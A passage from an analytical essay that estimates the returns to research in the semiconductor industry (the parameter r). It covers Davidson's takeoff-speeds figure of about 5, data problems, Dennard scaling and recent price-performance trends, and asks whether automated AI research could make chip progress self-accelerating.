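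Both series rose 8-fold, but the narrow series took 43 years and Nintil's took 20, so they imply different values of r. Effort in Nintil's series grew by 10.5% a year, which makes r about 3.3 if transistor counts kept doubling every two years. The narrow series gives 7.3.

Nintil's figure is probably too low for the whole industry. TSMC was fairly small in 1995 and later took over manufacturing that other firms used to do themselves, so its research grew faster than the industry's. This is a milder version of the problem with counting only Intel, but it shows how much r can vary with the choice of firms and years, even with data from the same source.

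Nintil also suggests that the fall in research productivity may partly reflect badly run companies. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while AMD's rose only 2.4-fold. From 2016 to 2020, however, AMD's processors became about six times as fast on a single-core test, while Intel's became 1.5 times as fast. AMD started from far behind and relied on TSMC's manufacturing research, so the comparison overstates AMD's research productivity. But if a growing share of Intel's spending was wasted, useful research grew by less than 6.8% a year and r is above 5.

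### Rising returns within firms

A different objection is that research hasn't become less productive at all. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used confidential Census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. They argue that if research productivity were falling by 8% to 10% a year within firms, as Bloom and colleagues' data on public companies suggest, managers would have noticed and cut research spending. Instead, firms have steadily increased it.

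They estimated how a firm's output responds to its stock of past research, accounting for its labour, equipment and materials. They calculated the stock by adding each year's research spending and writing off part of the existing stock as obsolete. The percentage gain in output from 1% more research has risen substantially since the 1970s. The return on an extra dollar in the stock has doubled, whether they wrote off 10% of the stock each year or 30%.

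These results can fit with Bloom and colleagues' findings, because a company's gain from research isn't the same as the industry's. If one chip company brings out a better processor and takes customers from another, its sales grow much more than the industry as a whole advances. The other company's research loses its commercial value, even though engineers may still build on it. Ando and colleagues think this rivalry has increased. Firms now need a higher return on research because rivals make it obsolete sooner.

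The study covers manufacturing as a whole and gives no separate result for chips. It measures how much output rises with a 1% increase in accumulated research, which is closer in form to r than to research productivity. If the same upward trend held for the whole chip industry, r would have been higher in recent decades than in the 1970s. So the study is evidence against the idea that research is failing, but it doesn't suggest that 5 is too high.

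### The falling ability of researchers

Research productivity may have fallen partly because the average researcher became less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. The share of the workforce in research roughly tripled over that period, and they argue that the people who joined were on average less suited to it than those who would have become researchers anyway.

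Ekerdt and Wu infer the fall in average researcher ability mainly from earnings. In a survey of college graduates, people who left research for other work had earned less than researchers who stayed. If the people most likely to leave are also those who only narrowly chose research, then these marginal researchers are less able than average. Ekerdt and Wu combined this evidence with changes in the spread of earnings since 1960 to estimate how ability changed as the workforce grew. They attribute the fall to the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who became researchers declined, which slightly raised average ability.

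Bloom and colleagues' method corrects for lower ability among researchers only if it lowers their pay relative to other graduates. Suppose all graduates become half as productive and earn half as much. A chip company that employs the same number of people then spends half as much on them, but the wage used to adjust the spending has also halved. Measured research effort therefore stays the same, although the staff can do only half as much. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of the wage and got similar results.

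A fall of 49% over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. If researchers' ability in the chip industry fell at that rate and the wage adjustment missed all of it, effective research effort grew by 5.6% a year rather than 6.8%, and r is about 6. Chip companies may have kept hiring the most able researchers as research expanded elsewhere, in which case the correction is smaller.

For the whole economy, Ekerdt and Wu find that allowing for the fall in ability multiplies predicted long-run growth by 1.85. In the Jones equation, long-run growth is proportional to r, so the same correction would raise the economy's r from 0.32 to about 0.6, which is still below the threshold.

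The correction matters more for AI researchers than for human ones. An industry that hires more people may have to take some who are less suited to the job, but copies of an AI model are all equally able. Any part of the historical slowdown that came from declining ability should therefore disappear once AI does the research. If researchers' ability fell as much in chips as in the rest of the economy, the relevant r for a fully automated chip industry would be nearer 6 than 5.

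## Calculating r from spending and FLOP per dollar

The chip-technology loop depends on how much computation a dollar buys, and transistor counts are a proxy for that. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates r for FLOP per dollar directly, and puts it at 5.2 for graphics processors. Davidson used the estimate to study how long it might take to go from AI that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. That time depends partly on how much faster chips would improve if companies spent more on research.

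### How Davidson gets 5.2

Davidson starts with the narrow series of Bloom and colleagues' spending data, with equipment makers included. The data run to about 2015, and Davidson extends them using recent growth in research spending. Davidson then adjusts for inflation and adds up all the spending to date, which gives cumulative research input for each year.

The output figures come from a separate source, Epoch AI's data on the price and performance of graphics processors. Between 2006 and 2022, FLOP per dollar grew by 28% a year and cumulative research input by 5.4% a year. Dividing one by the other gives:

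r = 28% / 5.4% = 5.2

These are continuous growth rates. A continuous rate of 28% is about 32% compounded once a year, so FLOP per dollar doubled every two and a half years. Over the 16 years, price-performance rose about 88-fold, or 6.5 doublings, while cumulative research rose about 2.4-fold, or 1.25 doublings. Only continuous rates give exactly the same ratio as counting doublings. Dividing the annually compounded rates, 32% and 5.5%, would give 5.8, because compounding inflates the larger rate more.

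Davidson's values for other periods range from 4.3 to 7.1, and the figure for graphics processors is the central estimate. Davidson calls the estimates in this part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and says one significant figure would be more appropriate than two, so 5.2 means about 5.

Bloom and colleagues' baseline r is 5.1, close to Davidson's estimate, but the match is weaker confirmation than it looks. The ratios are similar because both of Davidson's growth rates are about a fifth lower than Bloom and colleagues'. The two calculations differ in the research they count, how they adjust for rising costs, the years they cover and the output they measure. With the narrow series that Davidson uses, Bloom and colleagues' method gives 7.3. Davidson's data on graphics processors are new evidence about output, but the spending data in the two calculations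 largely overlap.

### Yearly and cumulative spending

Yearly spending on chip research grew by about 4% a year after inflation between 2000 and 2020, more slowly than cumulative spending. Yearly spending had grown by about 10% a year in earlier decades, and the cumulative total is slow to reflect a slowdown. Dividing 28% by 4% would give an r of 7.

The growth rate of total spending to date is this year's spending divided by everything spent so far. If spending has grown at 5% a year for a long time, the total also grows at about 5% a year. If the industry then doubled its yearly spending overnight and returned to 5% growth, the total would initially grow at 10% a year. But it would be only 22% higher than otherwise after five years and 39% higher after ten. It would take about 14 years to be 50% higher, halfway to the doubling it eventually approaches.

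Davidson considers a more gradual increase, in which research spending grows by 17% a year once governments and companies recognise how much advanced AI could be worth. If r is 5.2, FLOP per dollar would eventually grow by 88% a year, doubling about every nine months. But if yearly spending switches from 5% growth to 17%, cumulative spending would be growing by only 8% a year after five years and 12% after ten. At ten years, FLOP per dollar would be growing by about 61% a year, or about 44% if λ is 0.5 rather than 1. Davidson also expects a lag of more than ten years before growth reaches its eventual rate, and notes that a one-off jump in spending would shorten it.

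An estimate based on yearly spending can therefore be badly wrong in the early years of a boom. In the first five years of Davidson's scenario, price-performance would grow by an average of about 35% a year and yearly spending by 17%. Dividing the first rate by the second would give an r of about 2, although the true value is 5.2. The same error could distort any estimate based on the years since 2022, if research spending has risen along with demand for AI chips.

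Because the total responds slowly to changes in yearly spending, errors in the spending figures after 2015 should have little effect on r. Those figures extend the original data and cover nearly half of Davidson's period. If yearly spending grew by 10% a year after 2015 rather than 4%, r would fall only to about 4.8.

### Prices or wages

Davidson adjusts spending for general inflation rather than for graduates' pay, so research input grows faster than it would under Bloom and colleagues' measure. If graduates' pay rose one percentage point a year faster than prices from 2006 to 2022, as it did in Nintil's figures for earlier years, adjusting for pay would reduce the growth of cumulative input to about 4.4% and raise r to 6.4.

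Research budgets pay for both people and equipment, so neither adjustment is quite right. Cunningham and colleagues show that research effort grows at the growth rate of spending minus the average growth rate of input prices, weighted by each input's share of the budget. If half of chip research spending goes to engineers, whose pay rises as in Nintil's figures, and the price of everything else rises with inflation, then r is about 5.7.

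Computation is harder to deal with. Cunningham and colleagues say that no ready-made price index suits AI research, because the price of computation falls quickly and wages don't. Chip designers also need a lot of computation to simulate and check their designs. Suppose computation takes up a tenth of the budget, its price falls by 28% a year, and the rest is split evenly as before. Research input then grows by about 8% a year, and r is only 3.5.

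The lower figure counts better computers as extra research input, so anyone who uses it should include better design tools as well as AI researchers in the chip-technology loop's feedback. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that the loop is weaker.

### Which research to count

An error in the level of spending doesn't affect r if spending is off by the same factor every year. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, estimates that the world spends about $100 billion a year on hardware research. It scales this up from Intel's $17.5 billion in 2022 and allows for a true figure ten times higher or lower. That uncertainty does affect estimates of how much an extra billion dollars would achieve.

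The estimate of r does depend on which kinds of research are counted, because some have grown faster than others. Bloom and colleagues' baseline series includes more work on processor design than the narrow series, and it grew about two percentage points a year faster between 1971 and 2014. If the same gap held after 2006, r would be about 3.8.

Counting only research on AI chips would lower it further. NVIDIA's research spending grew by 14% a year from 2005 to 2021, according to Davidson, and dividing 28% by 14% gives an r of 2. But NVIDIA's chips also depend on research at TSMC, ASML and many other companies. *GATE* puts NVIDIA's research spending at $5.3 billion in 2022. If that spending had grown steadily at 14% a year, its total would be about $38 billion. An r of 2 would then mean, implausibly, that another $38 billion could double price-performance twice even if TSMC and ASML stopped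 improving their technology.

Davidson thinks research on AI chips alone is more relevant in the short run, when companies can adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI. In the long run, progress may need entirely new kinds of computing, so it makes more sense to include other research on electronics or materials. Davidson puts all research on computing and electronics at about $400 billion a year, compared with about $80 billion for semiconductors. Including this broader research would lower r if it has grown faster than semiconductor research, and raise r if more slowly.

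The table below shows how these choices affect r when price-performance grows by 28% a year. Only the figure for Davidson's own measure is a published estimate.

| Measure of research input | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending instead of cumulative | 4% | 7.0 |
| Cumulative spending, adjusted for wages | 4.4% | 6.4 |
| Davidson's measure | 5.4% | 5.2 |
| Broader count of chip research | 7.4% | 3.8 |
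| Adjusted for the falling price of computation | 8% | 3.5 |
| NVIDIA only | 14% | 2.0 |

### How large an error would bring r down to 1

r would be 1 only if research input had grown as fast as price-performance, at 28% a year. Over 16 years that is an 88-fold rise, compared with the 2.4-fold rise in Davidson's data. Even if input had grown by 10% a year, or about fivefold over the period, r would be 2.8.

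Research is very unlikely to have grown 88-fold. If the industry spent $80 billion in 2022 and yearly spending had grown at 28% since 2006, it would have spent about $900 million in 2006. Intel's research spending alone would then have had to grow at least 19-fold in the 16 years to 2022. According to Nintil, Intel's spending rose 6.7-fold in the 19 years to 2015.

The output figure could also be wrong. If FLOP per dollar grew by only 15% a year, about half of Davidson's rate, r would be 2.8 with Davidson's measure of research. If research also grew by 10% a year, r would be 1.5. That is still above the threshold for full automation, but AI would have to do more than two thirds of the research before progress accelerated, rather than about a fifth.

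So errors in the two growth rates would have to be very large to bring r below 1. But this test assumes that the ratio of the growth rates equals r.

### When the ratio is misleading

Erdil and colleagues compared the ratio with a more careful method for Stockfish, a free chess program with unusually detailed records. They had about 255 measurements of how efficiently the program used computation, and they measured research input by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the ratio was 2.4. When they fitted the Jones equation to the full history, r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The ratio was almost three times too high, and it was above the threshold for self-acceleration while the fitted value was below it.

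Two conditions for using the ratio didn't hold for chess. Testing didn't grow steadily, and λ was only about 0.4, too low for the ratio to settle quickly.

Erdil and colleagues made the same comparison for the American economy and four other kinds of software. The ratio was always higher than the fitted value, by at most 40%. But for the four kinds of software they had only a single growth rate for output, so the fitted values depend heavily on their starting assumptions. For chips, r is about 3.7 if the ratio is 40% too high, and about 1.8 if it is as far off as it was for chess.

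Davidson's method partly avoids this problem by using cumulative input, which accounts for uneven spending if λ is 1. If λ is lower, the estimate needs a correction, but only a fairly small one for a spending history like the chip industry's. Suppose research spending grew by 10% a year until 2000 and by 4% afterwards, and price-performance grew by 28% a year from 2006 to 2022. Then r would be 4.5 if λ is 1 and 3.8 if λ is 0.5.

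### Smooth data contain little information

It would be better to estimate λ and β separately for chips, as Erdil and colleagues did for chess. This requires at least four measurements of the technology, and more if the data are noisy. It also requires periods in which research effort and the technology moved differently, because only the ratio λ/β can be estimated from steady growth.

Erdil and colleagues find that, for the American economy, the logarithms of research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, they account for this by multiplying the number of observations by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation. By that rule, 67 years of data give about as much information about λ and β as three observations would if the two series were uncorrelated.

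The data on chips may be even less informative. If the correlation was 0.99, the 17 yearly observations from 2006 to 2022 would be worth about a third of one observation. Bloom and colleagues' transistor series can't help, because they assume that it grew at a constant rate. New data on chips would be most useful if they covered a sudden rise or fall in research effort and enough later years to show its effect.

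### Whether research caused the progress

A ratio of growth rates can't show that research caused chips to improve. Suppose chips had improved by 28% a year for reasons unrelated to research, and chip companies had always spent the same share of their sales on research. If sales had grown by 5.4% a year for long enough, the ratio would still be 5.2.

Erdil and colleagues tested for this in data on the American economy. They couldn't reject the possibility that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on productivity. The p-value was 0.13, which falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They say a similar criticism applies to the other fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, including chips.

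λ can't plausibly be zero for chips. Companies such as TSMC and ASML develop each new manufacturing process deliberately, and the new chips wouldn't exist without that work. This shows that research has some effect, but not how much slower progress would have been if the industry had spent half as much.

Spending may also respond to the prospects for progress. Research will appear more productive than it is if companies invest more when improvements look easy to find, and less productive if they invest more when they are struggling to keep up with Moore's law. Erdil and colleagues say the bias could go either way in their chess data.

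Economists usually deal with this by looking for an instrument, something that changes research effort but affects progress in no other way. Erdil and colleagues couldn't find a good one for chess. For chips, a government subsidy might work if it raised research spending for reasons unrelated to the state of the technology. But governments may subsidise chips when they expect rapid progress, and many subsidies also pay for factories.

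### Research that nobody counted

Progress in one field often depends on progress in another. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of Erdil and colleagues' work, gives computer hardware as an example of a hidden input to software. Faster hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms, some of which are more efficient. Dividing software progress by the growth in the number of software researchers therefore credits those researchers with some of what better hardware made possible.

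Progress in chips also depends on inputs that Davidson's data leaves out, including design software and university research in physics and chemistry. If these inputs contributed as much to progress as the research in the data, and both grew at the same rate, the ratio would still be 5.2, but r for the research in the data alone would be 2.6.

The relevant figure depends on what AI automates. If AI speeds up outside research as well as the work at chip companies, the full 5.2 applies. If it automates only the work at chip companies and other research continues at its old pace, 2.6 is a closer estimate.

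### Confidence intervals and newer estimates

Davidson's range of 4.3 to 7.1 shows how the result varies between periods. It isn't a confidence interval, so it doesn't show how far an estimate might be from the true value because of random variation in the data. Erdil and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for several types of software, but their case studies don't include chips. If anyone has published one for chips, *GATE* doesn't use it.

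One of the software estimates suggests how wide such an interval might be. For SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, Erdil and colleagues had one growth rate for output and one for input, much as Davidson did for graphics processors. The ratio of the two rates was 4.2, and the 90% interval for r ran from 1.3 to 6.9. With the same relative spread, a ratio of 5.2 would have an interval of about 1.6 to 8.6. This is only a rough guide, because the spread depends on the SAT solver data and on what Erdil and colleagues assumed before seeing them.

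Newer work has mostly looked at software or reused the older figure for chips. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) apply the ratio method to AI software. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of about 1, a figure they treat as rough. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than they assume. A sudden rise in inputs makes the ratio less reliable, as with a boom in chip research.

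*GATE* takes its r for chips, and the range of 4.3 to 7.1, from Davidson, so it isn't a second measurement. It assumes that λ is 0.4 for research labour, based loosely on the chess results, and sets β to 0.077 so that λ/β is 5.2. It then assumes that a 1% rise in spending raises research labour by only 0.35%, which reduces λ to 0.14 and r to about 1.8 when the input is measured in dollars.

The 0.35 may be reasonable for a sudden surge in spending, when companies compete for a limited number of trained engineers and drive up their pay. But Davidson measured research input in dollars, so the 5.2 already reflects how much labour those dollars bought in the past. With *GATE*'s default values, if research spending kept growing at 5.4% a year, growth in price-performance would eventually slow to about 10% a year, compared with 28% in the data behind the 5.2.

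## Whether returns have been stable since 1970

Davidson's 5.2 describes the years from 2006 to 2022. If r was different in earlier decades, it may change again before AI takes over chip research. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also gives values for other periods, using a different series for FLOP per dollar:

| Period | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar | r |
|---|---|---|---|
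| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |

FLOP per dollar doubled about every 14 months before 2008, then every three years over the next ten years. Growth in cumulative research slowed too, but by less, so r fell from 7.1 to 4.3.

All three values of r depend on just three readings of FLOP per dollar, for 1970, 2008 and 2018, which Davidson took from a 2020 forecast of AI progress by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An error in the 2008 reading would shift the values for the two shorter periods in opposite directions. If the true 2008 figure were half the reading, r would be 6.9 before 2008 and 5.5 afterwards. If it were double, r would be 7.3 before 2008 and 3.0 afterwards.

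### Dennard scaling and its end

There is also a physical reason to expect r to have fallen during the 2000s. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion. To fit twice as many transistors into the same area, they make each one 71% as long and wide. Its voltage and current also fall to 71%, so it uses half the power, and the chip gives off no more heat per square millimetre. Each transistor also switches about 41% faster because it has less charge to move.

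A chip with twice as many transistors, each 41% faster, can do up to 2.8 times as much arithmetic, so each doubling of transistors brings 1.5 doublings of computation. If transistor counts grow by 35% a year and chips cost the same, computation per dollar grows by about 52% a year, which is most of the 61% in Davidson's table.

Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the supply voltage. Transistors that switch on at a lower voltage leak more current when they are off, and lowering the switch-on voltage by less than a tenth of a volt can increase the leakage tenfold. Supply voltages stayed near one volt, and faster chips would have overheated. In 2004 Intel cancelled a planned high-speed processor and turned to chips with two cores, each a complete processor. The clock speeds of desktop processors then stayed near 3 or 4 billion cycles per second for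 years.

AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines*, a collection of data on computing trends, shows that gains in energy efficiency have slowed too. Performance per watt probably doubled every 1.5 years from 1945 to 2000, but by 2015 it was doubling about every 2.5 years.

If research had kept increasing transistor counts as productively as before, losing the extra speed would have cut r for computation by a third, from 7.1 to about 4.7. That falls between Davidson's 4.3 for 2008 to 2018 and 5.2 for graphics processors, so the end of Dennard scaling could explain most of the decline. The match is only rough because designers in the 1990s also split each instruction into shorter steps, which made clock speeds rise faster than Dennard's rule implies.

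Chip companies have since found other ways to use more transistors:

- More cores let a chip do many calculations at once. Graphics processors have thousands of small ones. This suits AI, which consists largely of multiplications that don't depend on each other, but helps much less with programs that have to run in sequence.
- Specialised circuits do one kind of work very efficiently. NVIDIA's tensor cores, introduced in 2017, multiply whole blocks of numbers together.
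- New transistor shapes reduce leakage. Since about 2012, manufacturers have raised the transistor's channel into a fin with the controlling gate on three sides. The newest designs put the gate all the way round.
- Advanced packaging joins several pieces of silicon so closely that they work as one chip. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips join two large processors and surround them with stacks of memory.

Under Dennard scaling, making transistors smaller also made them faster and more efficient. Each of these gains now requires separate research. Packaging improves price-performance less than it improves performance, because a chip with twice as much silicon costs more to make.

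### How much of the slowdown comes from a lower r

Growth in FLOP per dollar fell by 38 percentage points, from 61% to 23%. Part of this drop would have happened even with a constant r, because cumulative research was growing more slowly. If r had stayed at 7.1, research growth of 5.4% would have increased FLOP per dollar by about 38%. By this calculation, slower research growth accounts for 23 points of the drop and a lower r for the other 15.

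Changing r first gives a different split. If r had fallen to 4.3 while research kept growing by 8.5% a year, FLOP per dollar would have grown by about 37%. The fall in r then accounts for 24 points of the slowdown and slower research growth for 14. Neither order is more correct, because the two changes multiply. In proportional terms, each accounts for about half.

Davidson also finds that the model predicts only part of the slowdown. The unexplained part is smaller for graphics processors, which improved by 28% a year, 10 percentage points below the 38% expected if r had not changed.

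The two causes may also be connected. If improvements became harder to find after Dennard scaling ended, chip companies had less reason to expand their research. The lower r would then have partly caused the slower research growth.

### Other series for the same decades

Other measurements of FLOP per dollar give very different values of r, even for the same years. The table below calculates r by dividing each growth rate in FLOP per dollar by 5.4%, Davidson's growth rate for cumulative research. AI Impacts measured processors in general. Epoch AI used 470 graphics processors, the data behind Davidson's r of 5.2, and separately measured the highest FLOP per dollar available each month and 26 graphics processors common in AI research. Ponce, a data analyst, charted the highest FLOP per dollar available over time from a smaller set of 51.

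| Series | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2011–2017 | 14–23% | 2.7–4.3 |
| Epoch AI, best value each month, 2006–2021 | 23% | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, all graphics processors, 2006–2021 | 28% | 5.2 |
| Ponce, best value, 2008–2022 | 33% | 6.1 |
| Epoch AI, models common in AI research, 2006–2021 | 33% | 6.2 |

Sampling error is fairly small for the full set of graphics processors. Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 2.24 to 2.72 years, which corresponds to an r between 4.7 and 5.7 if the research figure is right. For the models common in AI research, the interval is 1.54 to 3.13 years, so r could be between 4.1 and 8.3. Epoch AI suspects that this trend is faster partly because of AI researchers' choices, as they may have started with mediocre processors and later bought better ones.

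The figure for 1970 to 2008 is uncertain too. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports two long-run estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Instructions per second per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years, a growth rate of 41%, and floating-point operations per second per dollar rose tenfold every 7.7 years, a growth rate of 30%. If these rates held between 1970 and 2008, r would be 4.8 or 3.5 rather than 7.1.

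If we use the slower of these estimates for the early decades and Epoch AI's 28% for the later ones, r would have risen instead of fallen. But Davidson's early figure isn't an outlier. AI Impacts gives a tenfold improvement every four years for the quarter-century before its study, a rate of 58%, which would make r 6.8. The end of Dennard scaling is good evidence that r fell for processors in general, but we can't tell from these series by how much.

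### Price-performance and research since 2022

Price-performance sped up during the 2020s, although Davidson's model predicted that progress would keep slowing because cumulative research was growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of indicators updated in November, gives the improvement since 2023 as 49% a year, or 40% as a continuous rate. Epoch AI's earlier estimates were lower, at about 30% a year in Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024) and about 37% in early 2026.

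Research spending also grew faster after 2020. The industry spent $56 billion in 2014, according to Design & Reuse's *Top Semiconductor R&D Leaders Ranked for 2014* (2015), and $68.4 billion in 2020, according to Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record*, which is growth of only 3% a year before inflation. TechInsights' *Americas’ Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* gives Intel's $16 billion as 16% of the 2023 total, which implies a total of about $100 billion. Spending therefore grew by about 13% a year from 2020 to 2023, or 7% after inflation.

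The 20 largest chip companies spent nearly $99 billion on research and development in 2024, 17% more than the year before, according to TechSpot. NVIDIA's spending rose 47% to $12.5 billion, and TSMC's rose 8.8% to $6.4 billion. The industry total is less certain. Particle.news' *Samsung’s 71% R&D Surge Reshapes Chip Spending Rankings* attributes about 96% of all chip research spending to those 20 companies, which makes the total about $103 billion. But that would mean industry spending grew by only about 3%. If it grew as fast as spending at the 20 largest companies, the total was closer to $117 billion.

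Semiconductor companies spent roughly $115 billion on research in 2025, if research took its average share of sales. Gartner (2026), a market research company, puts the industry's revenue that year at $793 billion. Evertiq's *Semiconductor R&D spending to rise 9% after record in 2021* gives a four-decade average of 14.5% of sales for research.

These figures allow a rough update of r. If cumulative research was growing by 5.4% a year in 2022, and companies spent $80 billion that year, they had spent about $1.5 trillion in total. From 2023 to 2025 they added about $300 billion in 2022 dollars. That raised the total by 20%, or 6.1% a year. Dividing 40% by 6.1% gives an r of about 6.5. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for price-performance, 36% to 66% a year, gives a range for r of 5.0 to 8.3.

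Chips sold in 2025 depend on research from several years earlier, when cumulative research was growing more slowly. Using that earlier growth rate, 5.4%, would raise r to 7.4.

The spending figures also leave out toolmakers. ASML's research grew by 17% a year from 2016 to 2021, according to Davidson, so including equipment would probably raise research growth and lower r. Chinese research may also be missing. DIGITIMES reports that Chinese companies spent about $2 billion on research in 2023, or 2% of the industry's total, but TrendForce's *Moore Threads, MetaX Reportedly Top NVIDIA in R&D Ratios* (2026) puts spending by chip companies listed in mainland China at 107 billion yuan in 2025, about $15 billion. Much of this work aims to reproduce technology that foreign companies already have, so it may have added little to the best chips. If a complete count showed cumulative research growing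 by 8% a year, r would be 5.0.

A bigger problem is that the data cover only three years and include only one switch to a new generation of chips. Epoch AI finds that chips bought in 2024 had 23% better price-performance than those bought in 2023, and that chips bought in 2025 were 91% better than those bought in 2024. With research growing by 6.1% a year, the first comparison gives an r of about 3.4 and the second about 10.6, but r itself can't have tripled in a year.

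### Lower precision and other one-time gains

Part of the recent progress comes from doing less precise arithmetic. Computers traditionally store each number in 32 bits. AI models work almost as well with 16, and often with 8 or even 4. Circuits for shorter numbers are much smaller, so more of them fit on a chip.

Epoch AI estimates that, compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, tensor cores are on average about 11 times as fast with 16-bit numbers and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. On NVIDIA's H100, the 8-bit speedup is 59-fold.

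Davidson's estimate of 5.2 for r excludes these gains because Epoch AI measured every graphics processor with 32-bit arithmetic. Spread over the 16 years to 2022, an 11-fold gain would raise annual growth in price-performance for AI from 28% to 43%. Mixing precisions in this way would therefore raise r from 5.2 to 8.0.

The recent growth rate of 49% a year includes only some of this effect. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so an 8-bit operation counts for half as much as a 16-bit one. This removes the gain that comes simply from using shorter numbers, but not the gains from circuits that are unusually fast at one precision.

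Epoch AI lists the same 16-bit speed for NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300, but its price-performance series puts the GB300 about 32% ahead, mainly because it is faster with 4-bit numbers. Giving the GB300 the same price-performance as the GB200 would lower the growth rate since 2023 by about four percentage points and lower r from 6.5 to about 5.8.

Over a longer period, nearly all the progress in NVIDIA's leading chips came from specialised arithmetic. The GB300 is about 8 times as fast as the P100 of 2016 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but costs 5.5 times as much. Nine years of research therefore raised 32-bit price-performance only about 1.5-fold, compared with 37-fold by Epoch AI's bit-adjusted measure. Taken literally, the 32-bit figure would put r below 1.

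The 32-bit figure is the wrong one for AI, since hardly anyone trains large models in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and NVIDIA now gives most of the space on its chips to other circuits. But it shows how much recent progress depends on shrinking number formats, which can go from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, but no further. NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a conference talk, lists more efficient number formats among the directions for future chips, along with skipping calculations that involve zeros, better memory circuits and improved manufacturing.

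Gains that can happen only once may still belong in r. Chip companies found these improvements through research, and earlier progress also came from steps that nobody can repeat, such as the switch to fin-shaped transistors. But r will stay at 6 only if researchers keep finding new steps of similar size.

Changes in profit margins also distort the trend. NVIDIA kept 74.8% of its revenue after production costs in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). With production costs unchanged, a rise in that margin from 60% to 75% would make chips 60% more expensive. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs led NVIDIA to revise its pricing strategy for the 2028 fiscal year, so the next few years of price-performance data may reflect costs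 and pricing as well as research.

### Lasting decline or temporary dip

One interpretation is that r has been falling since the 2000s and will keep falling as chips approach physical limits. Dennard scaling won't return for silicon transistors of the present kind, and designers have few bits left to remove from number formats. AI Impacts reports that the price of ordinary computer memory fell tenfold about every five years on average from 1957 to 2020, but much more slowly after 2010. AI chips need a lot of memory, so they can't get cheaper as fast as their processors do.

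The Soft Machines blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* shows that the real research spending needed to double processing power has risen exponentially, and attributes only a small part of the rise to researchers' pay. The cost per doubling also rises exponentially when r is constant, so this isn't evidence that r is falling. If r were falling, the cost per doubling would rise by a growing percentage.

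Alternatively, r may vary from period to period and recover when a new technology arrives. Sandberg and Bostrom found that growth in instructions per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and later sped up. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* finds that, over much longer spans, every relevant measure of performance improved faster than exponentially. But research may have grown faster than exponentially too, so this doesn't show that r rose.

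*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an online essay, argues that recent data cover only the era of graphics processors. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve, so a short series can miss the jump to the next one. The essay fits a curve to data since 1900 and estimates that price-performance now doubles every 0.93 years. The doubling time for AI chips was 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025, so the fitted curve has been too optimistic so far.

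The recent data fit a single drop in the 2000s better than a steady decline. With an r of 5.2 and research growing by 6.1% a year, price-performance should have improved by about 37% a year after 2022. That is just inside Epoch AI's confidence interval, whereas the 30% implied by an r of 4.3 is outside it. So r doesn't appear to have fallen since 2018, although three years of data dominated by one generation of chips aren't enough to rule out a decline.

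Davidson says that r could return to its longer-run level or turn out lower than in 2008 to 2018. A new kind of hardware might also improve faster than the current kind.

### The margin above 1

All of Davidson's historical values are well above the self-acceleration threshold. The fall from 7.1 to 4.3 matters more for partial automation. In the simplest model, AI would need to do 14% of chip research for progress to accelerate if r is 7.1, 23% if r is 4.3, and 37% if r is 2.7, the lowest value from AI Impacts' data.

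Even if r is falling steadily, it may take a long time to reach 1. The midpoints of Davidson's two periods, 1989 and 2013, are about 18 doublings of FLOP per dollar apart, and r fell by 2.8 between them. If r kept falling by the same amount per doubling, it would reach 1 about 22 doublings after 2013. About five of those doublings had happened by 2025. The remaining 17 or so would improve price-performance roughly 100,000-fold, provided that physical limits didn't bring r down sooner.

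The margin is smaller if the ratio of growth rates overstates r by 40%, the largest gap that Erdil and colleagues found outside chess. Dividing by 1.4 lowers Davidson's estimate from 4.3 to 3.1 and the estimate from AI Impacts' data from 2.7 to 1.9. At 1.9, full automation would still make progress accelerate, but partial automation would do so only if AI did more than half of the research.

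## Learning-curve studies: research or production experience

The estimates of r so far are based on the assumption that research produced all the progress in chips. But chip companies have also made more and more chips, and manufacturing usually improves with experience. If production experience accounts for some of the progress, r is lower than Davidson's 5.2.

AI systems could add researchers much faster than companies could add factories. So the more of the past improvement in chips came from production experience, the less automated research would speed up further improvement.

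### Wright's law

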